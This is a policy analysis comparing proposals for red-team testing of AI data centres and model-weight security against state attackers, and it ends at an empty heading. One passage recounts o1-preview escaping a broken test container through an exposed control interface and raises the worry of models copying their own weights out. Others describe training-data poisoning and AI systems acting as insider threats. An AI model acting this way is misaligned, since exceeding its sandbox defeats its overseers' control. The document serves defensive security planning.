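The published text sets no pass mark for any of these exercises and no fixed interval for repeating them, and it gives no one a right to see the results. Redacted passages follow the data centre recommendation, so the complete version may contain more. The text also doesn't specify whether NSA staff would attack a company's systems or only advise while private teams did so.

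The brothers' most practical idea is to begin with prototypes. Engineers could set up one AI chip, or eight with a simulated network, let testers attack the setup, and correct the design before building a larger version. This avoids a difficulty with RAND's plan to test each layer of a working system, which exposes valuable weights to the testers. Testers would still have to attack the finished building, because a prototype has no night shift or delivery entrance.

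Early testing matters because some flaws are very hard to fix later. For example, defences against electromagnetic eavesdropping can require more distance between the servers and the walls. Edouard Harris told TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that nobody can make secure enough. Harris and his brother had also watched a demonstration in which attackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. This is much less serious than stealing a large model's weights, but a thief who had the weights would also need the architecture to run the model.

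Much of this testing concerns sabotage, which RAND's framework for weights leaves out. The brothers argue that a company in a race cannot separate sabotage from theft. If an attacker destroys its secure data centre, the company must either stop work or move its model to a less secure one, where the attacker can steal it. They acknowledge that the argument fails if a company is willing to stop, because it could then keep the weights in safe storage. A red team could test this route to theft without damaging anything, by announcing that the main site is out of action and watching where the staff move the weights.

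The brothers also set a different aim for defences against sabotage. Since no building is impregnable, they want attacks to be difficult enough that the United States can tell who was responsible and threaten to retaliate. An exercise with that aim would have to test the investigators as well as the guards. After a mock attack, the investigators would try to work out which country the testers were imitating, using only the evidence the testers left behind.

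The brothers believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all tasks, would almost certainly need SL5 protection. One expert who often works with leading developers told them that the next generation of models could already need SL4, which would take at least 18 months to two years to implement. Intelligence officials said that criminal groups often have training or backing from a state. A developer at SL3 that hires testers to imitate an ordinary criminal gang may therefore be preparing for too weak an attacker.

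The 2025 report also uses the term "red teamers" for people who would try to deceive members of a national AI project with the help of the project's own models. That exercise measures how persuasive a model is, not how well the project's buildings or networks are secured. Another kind of model test is more relevant to weight security. The brothers recount a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to retrieve text from a software container, a closed-off environment for running programs. When a bug kept the container from starting, the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new container that printed the text. The test therefore also revealed a flaw in the testers' own network security. The brothers worry that a future model might copy its own weights to the outside. A developer could check for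 this risk by deliberately running a similar test, with the model as the attacker and a worthless file in place of the weights.

### From licences to a joint project

The two reports give the government different means of making a company act on a test. The 2024 plan relies on a regulator that can refuse permission. The 2025 report is mainly about a possible national project to build superintelligence, in which the government would partner with AI companies. The brothers suggest that the Department of Energy oversee the project in a limited role that includes close monitoring of security. The government would pay for security directly, because investors have little reason to. The project would also need to be able to halt development if security data pointed to a serious breach.

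The brothers' view of China may partly explain the change. They consider falling behind because of burdensome security just as bad as losing secrets through weak security, and a regulator that can stop a training run fits badly with that concern. They still see a need for binding rules, and expect that the president or Congress will have to set stricter and more consistent requirements for data centres, whose security now depends mostly on contracts with customers.

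They also propose that the president reward AI data centres that meet certain security requirements by exempting them and their power plants from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews. Passing a red-team exercise could be one of those requirements, although the brothers do not propose it. A White House official warned them that opponents can challenge such exemptions in court. An exemption would also give the government most of its influence before construction, because the company would have less to lose from failing a test once the data centre was built.

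For a national project, the brothers want overseers to talk directly and constantly to technical staff, who would have legal protection as whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. Government officials had complained to the brothers that companies' policy teams filtered the information officials received. An engineer on the project who saw a red team's finding go unrepaired would have to report it, and the overseers could act. At a private company outside the project, the 2025 recommendations would bring in better testers, but management could still leave their findings unaddressed in a Slack channel for months.

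## Institute for Progress: attacks by US government teams

Writers for IFP proposed that government agencies carry out test attacks on AI companies themselves, whereas the Harris brothers left it unclear whether the NSA would do so or only advise private teams. Over about a year, the IFP proposal grew more specific, from a general call for government help in October 2024 to quarterly exercises led by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks.

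### From a security target to a standing red team

In *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, the second part of IFP's series on data centres, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta recommended that the next generation of AI clusters, groups of linked computers that train a model together, should reach SL4, with plans to go higher. They thought SL4 was ambitious but probably attainable, and that companies would need the government's help because most lacked the expertise to stop attacks by the most capable states and many lacked the incentive.

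The clusters Fist and Datta expected would be hard to test. They thought that by 2030 the largest would hold about a million AI chips, draw five gigawatts and probably span several data centres, perhaps in different parts of the country. A red team would have to attack each site and the links between them, since a thief could pick the weakest. The government has experience with only part of this. Amazon had built an isolated cloud for the CIA's top-secret data, but Fist and Datta doubted that it could also support training across many thousands of chips.

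The Institute for Progress's evidence that AI companies were already targets is real but modest. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and stole details of the company's technology, and in March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for two Chinese firms. An ordinary contractor with an employee's login could have simulated both thefts in a test. A better argument for simulating state-level attacks is that hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key and used it to reach the email of senior US officials.

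Fist and Datta describe the red team in the sequel, *Special Compute Zones* (Institute for Progress, 2025). The team would carry out penetration tests of advanced AI data centres. Six organisations could help it test "regularly and rigorously": the Department of Defense, the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, Cyber Command and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Fist and Datta do not say who would lead the team or how often it would test. They also suggest that the NSA red-team the designs of data centres.

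The tests would use "the most sophisticated known attacks", which would include zero-days if "known" means known to the agencies, but not if it means known to the public.

Fist and Datta intend the red team to help companies, not to examine them. They would require companies to invest in strong security, including compliance with existing standards such as the Defense Department's strictest certification for contractors. They consider those standards incomplete and poorly targeted for AI data centres, so they also want agencies to assist companies directly. This assistance includes the red team, background checks on staff and the tracking of shipments. A company could therefore still argue that it had met its obligations after the red team stole its weights, provided it had the required certifications.

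In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist proposed putting the red team under an "AI infrastructure czar", a presidential appointee who would coordinate the agencies.

The Institute for Progress (2025) repeated the plan in its submission on the federal AI Action Plan, dated 15 March, but with less detail about testing. It listed penetration testing among several ways to help data centres, without specifying which agency would do it or how often. It added a proposal that the Defense Department build and run a pilot SL4 cluster and use it to develop red-teaming protocols and other security measures. It wrote that no AI training data centre had yet reached SL4. A pilot would let government teams practise attacks on a system the government owned, where they could make mistakes without interrupting a company's work.

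### Nevo's quarterly exercises

Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, published later in 2025, also calls for government teams to carry out test attacks. It adds details on who leads the teams and when they test, and it requires some repairs.

The exercises would cover "strategically important AI systems". Nevo does not define these or say who would pick them. The phrase is broader than Fist and Datta's "advanced AI data centers", because a system can include the engineers' laptops and offices. Nevo's programme is meant to prevent theft, malicious modification and sabotage, so the attackers would presumably try to alter a model or shut it down as well as copy it.

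Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, show why modification needs its own test. In their fictional example, Chinese operatives steal several engineers' logins, study how the company filters its training data, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will let through. The next model writes subtly flawed code for American users. The operatives never copy the weights, so a red team that counted only stolen weights as a success would have no reason to try this attack. Banerjee and Aarne also want government-led exercises, but with intelligence agencies attacking the infrastructure and private firms specialising in machine-learning security trying to poison the models.

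Nevo's attackers could use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and use unspecified "other techniques". The choice of agencies suits these methods, since the NSA and Cyber Command specialise in computer networks and the CIA in recruiting and running human sources, although Nevo does not divide the tasks among them. RAND found that top-priority state operations stand out mainly in physical entry and influence over people, so the CIA's part may matter more than the extra hackers. But Nevo does not mention recruiting an employee or placing an agent among new hires, the slow methods at which an intelligence service has the greatest advantage.

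Nevo does not define "live-fire", a military term for practising with real ammunition. Here it probably means using real exploits on working systems, rather than talking through an imaginary attack in a tabletop exercise. Working systems have customers and often hold the real weights, so the agencies would need rules about when to stop, which Nevo does not provide.

Some tests would start with an insider's login, as RAND had recommended, to check whether the defences can stop a rogue employee. Nevo does not repeat RAND's advice to give the attackers the system's design and code, although a team without this information could spend much of each quarter working out what it was attacking.

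Finally, the developer would have to fix critical flaws found in the exercise quickly. This rule addresses the problem Gladstone's sources described, that known flaws went unfixed for months, but it conflicts with the use of secret exploits. Suppose the NSA breaks in through an undisclosed flaw in a common operating system. The developer cannot fix the flaw without learning what it is, and often only the software's maker can fix it. Once the maker does, the NSA can no longer rely on the flaw against foreign targets. The agency therefore has a reason to withhold its best exploits, which would remove much of what was supposed to distinguish the exercise from a commercial one. To avoid this, the agency could tell the developer only where the attackers got in, so that the developer could strengthen the defences behind that point.

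Nevo also proposes testing components, which would leave fewer weaknesses for the attack teams to find. The government would set up dedicated facilities where testers try to break into AI hardware or read secrets from its physical emissions. An NSA centre would refine methods of searching software for weaknesses and pass those methods on to AI companies, whose code can run to billions of lines.

### What changed after the RAND report

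Nevo had led RAND's study of weight security a year earlier. The table sets RAND's hired red team beside the exercises in the essay.

| Feature | RAND (2024) | Nevo for IFP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Outside specialists hired by the developer | Teams led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA |
| Target | Defences around model weights | Strategically important AI systems |
| Interval | None given | Every quarter |
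| Help for the attackers | Design, code, employee logins and further access on request | Insider logins in some tests |
| Zero-days | A separate team looks for them at SL5 | The attackers use them |
| Repairs | No general rule | Compulsory and rapid for critical findings |

The difference comes largely from the documents' purposes. RAND left government action out of its scope, whereas Nevo wrote the essay for a collection of policy ideas, and almost every recommendation in it assigns work to a federal agency. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, again described what companies would need, and added that companies might not be able to implement some measures at the top two levels without the government. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Nevo changed position between 2024 and 2025.

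Nevo's claim that commercial penetration testing cannot replicate advanced state techniques goes further than RAND, which relied on hired specialists even at SL5. The two positions are compatible if Nevo means ordinary commercial testers rather than the elite teams RAND had in mind, or if former state hackers keep their skills after leaving government but lose access to its zero-days and intercepted communications. Nevo does not say which is meant.

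The essay also gives no evidence for the claim, such as a case in which an agency broke into a system that a good private team had failed to enter. Its other arguments are that the country would need years to protect AI systems against hostile states and that companies will not pay for enough security. These are reasons for public money and public rules, but they do not show that the attackers must work for the government. That conclusion depends entirely on the claim about techniques, which rests on the word of one well-informed author, although an agency could hardly publish proof of it.

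### Faster permits in exchange for security

IFP blames weak security on competition between developers. Nevo adds a second cause, that a company bears only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. As evidence that companies do not plan to protect their systems well enough, Nevo cites the published plans of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind promised only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Companies may do more than they promise, but neither had committed to anything close to SL4.

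Fist and Datta's remedy is a trade, which Datta (2025) described in *Compute in America*, a talk on the series. The government offers quicker and more certain energy development, and in return "it can require adequate security". The trade would apply in "special compute zones", regions where the government would speed up the construction of clusters of at least five gigawatts and their power plants.

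Energy provides strong leverage because companies can face long delays in getting it. Fist and Datta estimate that building a data centre costs about $11,250 a year for each advanced chip, spread over four years, while the electricity for that chip costs about $550 a year. Cheaper power would therefore matter much less to a company than getting power sooner. New transmission lines take ten years on average. Datta described the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line, which entered the regulatory process in 2014 and was finished in 2024, after years of lawsuits.

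The legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries that matter to national defence. Under its Title III, the government could lend money for power plants, simplify environmental reviews and attach security conditions to this support. As precedents, Fist and Datta cite the 2009 grants for modernising the electricity grid, which required cybersecurity plans, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories and lets the Commerce Department demand regular security reports and take money back from companies that break its conditions. The power to reclaim money would keep some pressure on a company after its data centre was running. Fist and Datta also suggest paying out certain energy loans in stages, as projects reach agreed milestones. The government could make a red-team exercise one of those milestones, although they do not propose it.

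The trade would not cover many of the places where weights are kept. Fist and Datta explained in their October 2024 IFP paper that a company can train a model wherever it finds enough power, but the data centres that answer customers' requests work better near those customers and can be far smaller. A company could train a model in a well-defended zone and then copy the weights to a dozen ordinary buildings near large cities, none of which had needed a special permit, and a thief would target one of those buildings instead. The government could close this gap by writing contracts that apply wherever the model is kept, and Fist and Datta do want to bind the users of the new data centres as well as their builders and operators. Nevo's exercises would avoid this gap if "strategically important AI systems" included every copy.

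A company can also decline the offer. Fist and Datta note that Gulf states are courting AI companies with cheap energy and large investment funds. Stricter security conditions in a zone make those offers more attractive, so the government can ask only for as much security as the saved time is worth to the company. Companies may accept good locks and background checks in exchange, but it is much less certain that they would accept SL5, with its isolated networks and eight independent layers. IFP gives no estimate of what SL5 would cost a developer.

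### Tools for SL5 before anyone has to use them

In the essay, Nevo postpones this conflict by not asking companies to adopt SL5 now. Nevo instead recommends "optionality", in which the country would spend two to three years developing the tools to raise security quickly, up to SL5, without necessarily using them all. If an AI system later proved vital to national security, the government or the company could protect it at once. Adoption might be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory, depending on the need. Nevo argues that preparing the tools does not in itself slow AI development, which makes the plan easier to accept for people who worry about losing a race with China.

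According to Nevo, no existing site could both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against a top-priority state operation. The essay therefore proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch, and finally full-scale SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model that proved dangerous after training.

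Quarterly attacks fit less easily into a plan to wait, because a company cannot save a red-team exercise for later. If Cyber Command attacked an SL2 or SL3 system with zero-days and physical break-ins, it would probably succeed every quarter, and most of its findings would concern defences that the company had knowingly put off. The rule on rapid repair would then force the company to install those defences instead of waiting.

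The plan makes more sense if the exercises begin for each system only after somebody has declared it strategically important. Until then, the agencies could attack the pilot sites, which would improve the tools and train the attackers. Nevo does not state this order, but it follows from the essay's wording, which limits the exercises to important systems. This order also makes the missing definition a more serious problem, because whoever declared a system important would in effect decide when its developer had to pay for SL5.

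### Money, law and test results

Nevo estimates the cost of SL5 data centres but not of the exercises. RAND's classes of attack allow a rough estimate. Quarterly exercises at five developers would come to 20 a year. At $10 million each, RAND's maximum for a routine state operation, they would cost $200 million a year. At $1 billion each, RAND's budget for a top-priority operation, they would cost $20 billion a year, which no agency is likely to spend on practice. The exercises would therefore have to be much smaller than the attacks they imitate. IFP does not say whether the agencies, the companies or the borrowers in a compute zone would pay.

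The legal position is also unsettled. US law gives the CIA no police powers and no internal security role at home, and IFP does not identify a law that would let the agency break into an American company's offices, even as an exercise. A company could permit attacks on its own buildings and computers, but not on its landlord's cameras, its cloud provider's servers or an engineer's private phone, all of which a foreign service would use. The contracts for a compute zone could secure the main companies' permission in advance, but Fist and Datta do not suggest this, and Nevo does not link the exercises to the zones. Nevo does want the National Security Council and the White House science office to coordinate the whole programme, but this would not give the agencies involved any new legal powers.

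Another gap is who would have access to the results. Engineers would need details to make repairs, but those details may be classified. Elsewhere in the essay, Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key staff so that agencies can warn companies about threats, and the same clearances could let those staff read a test report. Nevo does not say whether other developers with the same flaw would be told, or whether Congress or the public would learn that a company had failed. Circulating the reports widely would be dangerous because a complete set would describe ways into every leading AI company in the country. Fist and Datta's October 2024 paper for IFP lists both the NSA and the CIA among organisations that have had sensitive material stolen.

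After a failed test, the developer must fix the critical findings, but Nevo does not define "critical", set a deadline or say who would enforce the repairs. Nevo also does not require the attackers to try the same route again, though the next exercise, three months later, would be a natural time to do so. It is also unclear whether a developer would have to stop training or take a model offline until the repairs are made. A company could therefore lose its weights to the same mock attack in three consecutive exercises and keep selling the model throughout.

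## CNAS, the SL5 Task Force and other policy groups

Some groups that want to protect AI from hostile states say little about red-team testing. In 2025, researchers at CNAS recommended stricter security at AI companies but did not recommend red-team exercises to test it. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is meant to stop the most serious state operations. It does not include a red-team exercise, though a later version probably will.

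### CNAS: stricter requirements and no attack test

In March 2025, eight CNAS researchers responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the government work with companies to raise security requirements for AI developers and data centres, to stop adversaries from stealing American AI or interfering with it. Its summary of recommendations does not specify who should test security, how often, or against what class of attacker. An official could check compliance with such requirements by reading a company's policies, but that would not reveal a leaking interface or an unguarded loading bay.

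The CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) recommends two kinds of test, neither of which is an attack on a developer's defences. It recommends that federal agencies plan for compulsory tests of models for dangerous capabilities, in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. It also recommends that officials, companies and non-profits hold regular tabletop exercises on their response to an AI incident. An exercise about stolen weights might show that a company did not know whom to call, but it could not show whether a thief would get in, because the participants would assume that the theft had already happened.

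Egan and colleagues also want Congress to give AI whistleblowers more protection, which could help if a company ignored a red team's report. The former OpenAI researcher who told Gladstone about unrepaired flaws spoke anonymously. An employee with legal protection might instead take a test report to the government, though the government would still need the power to order repairs. The Harris brothers had proposed similar protection for staff of a national AI project, whereas the CNAS recommendation concerns private companies.

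CNAS is also linked to RAND's advice on testing through Josh Wallin, who peer-reviewed the 2024 report for RAND and co-wrote the March 2025 response with seven others. His review does not make CNAS a supporter of hired red teams. Peer reviewers judge a report's quality and do not have to agree with its advice, and CNAS takes no institutional positions and treats its publications as the views of their authors.

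### A task force that wants SL5 ready in advance

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a national security think tank. The task force had about 40 members that May. By March 2026 its technical group alone had 100, including government specialists and security engineers from leading AI companies.

Much like Nevo, the Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5. IST proposed in its comments to the White House, *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), that the government support preparations for SL5 and let companies decide whether to use them. It also suggested limited antitrust exemptions so that competitors could solve security problems together. IST did not mention testing, but such an exemption might let several developers share one elite red team and warn one another about its findings.

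The Task Force's estimate of how long a company would need to switch to SL5 has increased. IST's comments gave one to three months from the decision, its description of the project gives three to six, and Thiergart and colleagues now aim for six. Only two of Nevo's quarterly exercises would fit into six months. It would make more sense to test earlier, when a company has built its SL5 site but not yet moved its models there. Testers could then attack the building and network while they hold only dummy files, and the company could make repairs without exposing real weights.

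Lisa Thiergart led the project with IST's chief executive. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) proposed that policymakers support work towards SL4 and SL5 with funding and with red teaming by the intelligence agencies. This is close to Nevo's proposal, but the talk did not cover how often the red teaming should take place or what should follow a successful attack.

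In the same talk, Thiergart said that a very large share of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens and that the government's clearance process is too slow for the industry, which makes it harder to use the agencies. Nevo's faster clearances could let some engineers read a classified test report, but would leave out many others because the government generally grants clearances only to citizens. For those without clearances, the testers would have to write an unclassified version with enough detail to fix the flaw but no hint of the secret method, which may be impossible for some flaws.

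### Why the draft has no red-team exercise

The Task Force built its draft on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. A control is a standard requirement, often with blanks for an organisation to fill in. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce 43 controls in ten families, nearly all from this catalogue, and add guidance for SL5. They fill in some of the blanks and leave the rest to the company.

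The draft includes none of the catalogue's controls for assessment, authorisation and monitoring, a family that contains penetration tests, red-team exercises and attempts to break into buildings. The web edition, which Thiergart and colleagues updated on 4 June 2026, still has 43 controls in ten families.

Thiergart and colleagues chose the controls by how long they take to prepare, since a company cannot add secure buildings, special chips or new organisational skills at short notice. They do not discuss testing in this explanation, but it is consistent with their leaving testing out, because a company can hire testers much faster than it can construct a shielded building. They also write that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards, so they appear to have postponed testing rather than rejected it.

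The complete version will build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial list of those requirements, includes penetration testing by an independent team, red-team exercises, and penetration testing of facilities at IL6. It also includes a plan for tracking repairs and a formal authorisation, in which a senior official accepts the remaining risk before a system goes into use. If the Task Force keeps all of these, a company that failed a test would have to record how it planned to fix the flaw. The official could also refuse to let the system go into use, though in a private company that official would probably be an employee.

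Adopting IL6 would leave open how strong the attackers should be. According to myctrl.tools, the same red-team control already applies at IL4, two levels lower, and NIST lets each organisation define the exercises. A company could satisfy the control by hiring two contractors to run phishing attacks for a fortnight. To make it a test of SL5, the Task Force would have to specify the attackers' skills, budget, time and starting access, as it has added guidance to the 43 controls in the draft.

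Lead time is also a weaker reason for postponing the most demanding tests than for postponing ordinary ones. Finding suitable attackers, or giving an American agency the legal authority and staff to attack companies regularly, could easily take as long as constructing a building. Some test results come too late if testing starts at the end. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip designers must include security features before they send a design for manufacture, so if a red team found a design flaw in a finished chip, it could not be fixed until the next generation.

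An earlier document, the Task Force's *SL5 Control Catalog*, also starts from IL6 but selects some controls differently and adds some new ones. Red-team exercises would carry over from IL6 unless the Task Force removed them. The catalogue lets a company add controls if it makes further assumptions about its adversaries. The first two assumptions it lists are that an AI system may act as an insider threat and that the construction firm may be untrustworthy. Each would call for a different exercise. For the second, testers could act as the builders, hide a device in a wall before the site opens, and see whether the inspectors find it.

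### The tests the draft already contains

Although it has no mock attack on a company as a whole, the draft contains several narrower checks.

| Check | Who carries it out | When | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get information out of the system | The organisation | At an interval it chooses | Unspecified |
| Tests of systems and components during development | Whoever develops them | At every stage after design, as often as the organisation decides | Records that the developer followed the test plan, with the results |
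| Checks on a sample of AI chips | The organisation; NIST also allows outside assessors | Before it accepts the chips | The chip keeps its host computer out of protected memory, proves its identity and settings, and rejects unsigned firmware |
| Inspection of critical hardware for tampering | Unspecified | Before first use and periodically afterwards | X-ray images, analysis of materials and electrical tests |
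| Certification of secure facilities | The company's chief security officer or site security manager | Unspecified | Compliance with the relevant parts of the US intelligence community's building rules |

The chip checks have the clearest pass criterion of any test in the proposals. A chip either accepts unsigned firmware or rejects it, so two assessors should reach the same verdict. But the checks cover only a sample of chips, and the draft doesn't specify the sample size. If a state tampered with a handful of chips in a delivery of thousands, the checks could easily miss them.

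The attempts to get information out come closest to a red-team exercise. They would centre on what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models and only the software that needs direct access to the weights. Each enclave stays within one facility, and hardware caps the speed at which data can leave. The cap should make copying the weights take too long even if nobody notices the attempt. Testers could start inside, send data out as fast as possible and measure the rate, and the result would depend less on their skill than red-team results usually do.

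The draft does not specify the size of the cap. RAND's example of 50 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model is about 1.6 kilobytes a second. If a useful copy needs only a tenth of the original size, as RAND advises developers to assume, a thief who used the entire allowance would need two years to steal one. A company whose models produce large amounts of code and research notes may want a much higher cap. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if a model is substantially larger than the output the company needs from it. The hardware could therefore pass a test even if the cap were too high to protect the weights.

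A speed test also has to cover every route that stolen weights could take. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, lists three: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. Testers who measured only the main network might miss an administrator's connection with no speed cap.

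The Task Force's design adds a fourth route. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly, so a company must move a whole model on encrypted disks. A state with agents and burglars might prefer stealing those disks to waiting two years, although it would also need the keys. An exercise should include an ambush of the courier and an attempt to bribe or deceive whoever holds the keys. The draft does not call for a test of the bribe, although it would make one harder by requiring two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights.

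Thiergart and colleagues require a company to test any software in a way that suits the threat from states before running it in an enclave, but they give little guidance on how to do so. For details they refer to the control on testing during development, where their own guidance covers counterfeit parts, the origin of components, settings and physical inspection. NIST's accompanying text does mention penetration testing and code review as possible methods. A company that followed only the Task Force's guidance could inspect its chips thoroughly but do little adversarial testing of the software that handles the weights.

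An attack that reorders a program's operations deserves its own red-team exercise. Each operation may be harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the host computer may be able to run them in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip should enforce an approved order, or that the company should permit only larger bundles of operations that it has verified as safe, alone and in combination. They do not describe how the company would verify the bundles. RAND's terms for a hired red team would suit this work, since testers with the code could spend weeks looking for a harmful sequence that the engineers had missed.

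The draft also requires companies to screen outside data for content meant to poison a model or take control of it. Automated detectors quarantine suspect data, and people then review all or some of it. This review can catch false alarms, but it cannot show how much malicious content the detectors miss, because reviewers see only quarantined data. A company could measure this by having testers hide marked but harmless samples in incoming data and counting how many reach the training set. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they list how to test or certify detectors as an open question.

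### Buildings that the company certifies itself

The draft's requirements for buildings are unusually exact, which would make them easier for a physical red team to test. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. Metal enclosures around the most sensitive machines must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, though Thiergart and colleagues are still considering a lower requirement. Testers could set off a sensor at night and time the guards, or put a transmitter in an enclosure and measure the signal outside.

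Thiergart and colleagues borrowed the rules for the building from the US intelligence community but replaced government accreditation with self-certification, so the company's own security chief or site manager decides whether the building meets them. They ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. The certifying employee may be under pressure to open an expensive site on time, and may also have approved the design. A red team from outside the company would provide some independent evidence, particularly if its report went to the board as well as to that employee.

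Another of the draft's rules would complicate testing by outsiders. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a cleared escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. A tester with an escort cannot realistically simulate a break-in. The company could put its testers through its most thorough vetting, which would take time and shrink an already small pool of candidates, or it could run the break-in tests before the site holds anything secret.

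The Task Force appears to be working on both the missing exercises and a place to hold them. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page recruiting research fellows, includes projects to develop red-teaming frameworks, infrastructure and standards for SL5. It also describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies, where fellows would physically test the components. According to MATS, Thiergart now heads an organisation called Security Level 5 that continues this work. A prototype would let the Task Force measure how long a competent team needs to break each layer before setting a testing interval or pass mark in the standard.

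### Two think tanks with a smaller part in testing

IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of national-security proposals, recommends that CISA and the NSA lead a pilot in which AI systems help carry out many more penetration tests and red-team exercises on federal networks. The pilot would not cover the AI data centres that Fist and Datta wanted the same two agencies to help test, and at first it might compete with that testing for staff.

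If the pilot worked, the agencies could later use the same tools to test AI developers. But a company whose model searched a competitor's network for flaws might be able to read the findings in its own records if the model ran on its servers. An agency could avoid this by running the model on government computers. Automated attackers would be more useful for testing software than for testing defenses against break-ins or the recruitment of staff.

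The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) takes an approach close to the Task Force's. Its comparison of existing standards recommends starting from NIST's control set for high-impact systems and recording where the special networks in AI data centres need different or additional protection. NIST's set calls for penetration testing by an independent team but, unlike IL6, does not include red-team exercises or break-in tests of buildings, so a company that adopted it without additions could go without ever testing whether an intruder can get inside.

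The omission matters because the Foundation for American Innovation itself warns that physical attacks become more important when the attacker is a state. It also finds that, except at classified sites, current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against eavesdropping on equipment's electromagnetic signals. NIST has started to look at data centres in its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026).

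### The proposals compared

The table covers tests of buildings, networks, equipment and staff, but not tests of how models behave. "Unspecified" means the proposal recommends or allows for testing but leaves that point open.

| Proposal | Tester | Interval | Access given to testers | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Developer's security team and outside specialists it hires | Continuous penetration tests from SL3; none set for red-team exercises | Design, code, employee logins and more on request | One broken layer means the whole system has failed; no duty to stop work or tell the government |
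| Gladstone AI, 2024 plan | Unspecified; a licensing agency could decide | Unspecified | Unspecified | Agency could suspend a licence in an emergency |
| Gladstone AI, 2025 report | People with experience of state sabotage; private red teams alongside the NSA | During design and construction of data centres; otherwise unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Fist and Datta for IFP | A red team with help from six government organisations | "Regularly" | Unspecified | Unspecified |
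| Nevo for IFP | Teams led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA | Every quarter | Insider logins in some tests | Rapid repair of critical flaws |
| Chilukuri and colleagues and Egan and colleagues at CNAS | No attack test recommended | None | None | None |
| Thiergart and colleagues for the SL5 Task Force | No red team so far; the organisation tests for leaks, and developers of components test their products | Chosen by the organisation | Unspecified | Developers of components correct flaws; unspecified for leaks |
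| IAPS | CISA and the NSA with AI systems, on federal networks only | Repeated during a pilot | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Independent penetration testers, through NIST's control set | Chosen by the organisation | Unspecified | The organisation plans and tracks repairs, through the same control set |

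## Who can imitate a top state attacker

RAND would have the developer hire private specialists, Nevo would send teams from federal agencies, and the Harris brothers would use both. None of them cites a trial in which both kinds of team attacked the same target. The choice therefore depends on what each kind of team can do, what the law allows, and how government red teams have performed elsewhere.

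### What a private team can stand in for

A developer can hire a private team without waiting for the federal government. The contract specifies which buildings and systems the testers may attack, when they must stop, who pays for damage and when they must delete what they copied. If the team does poor work, the developer can replace it. Good firms employ people who once attacked foreign networks for a government, which is the background RAND wants, so a developer can buy a fair amount of state tradecraft.

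Former state hackers no longer have their old employer's zero-days, but an exercise can often do without them. A zero-day gives an attacker a position, such as control of the server that checks passwords, and the developer can give the testers that control directly and see how far they get. For every defence beyond that server, the result is about as informative as one from a real exploit. A developer could find substitutes for most of a state's other advantages too.

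| Advantage of a top state | Substitute for a private team | What the substitute leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | The access that the flaw would have given | Whether alarms react to an unfamiliar exploit |
| Years of preparation | Design documents and code on the first day | Whether anyone would notice the preparation |
| An agent on the staff | An employee who agrees to play the traitor | Whether a real employee would accept an approach |
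| Intercepted communications | Copies of selected staff messages | Interception that the company thought impossible |
| Tampered hardware | A harmless device hidden in a delivery | Implants too subtle for the inspectors to recognise |
| Knowledge of foreign services | A briefing from an intelligence agency | Methods that the agency will not reveal |

This approach is limited because a developer can give testers only the advantages that somebody has thought of. Few developers would have thought to give testers a recording of a chip's power consumption before researchers showed that it could reveal the architecture of a small model.

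Hiring privately also keeps intelligence agencies out of the developer's systems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. A developer that let the NSA attack its network might soon afterwards be waiting for the agency's view of a new model. Foreign customers may also object. For example, a European bank might accept a contractor, but not an American signals-intelligence agency, on the servers that process its documents.

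### What the agencies can add

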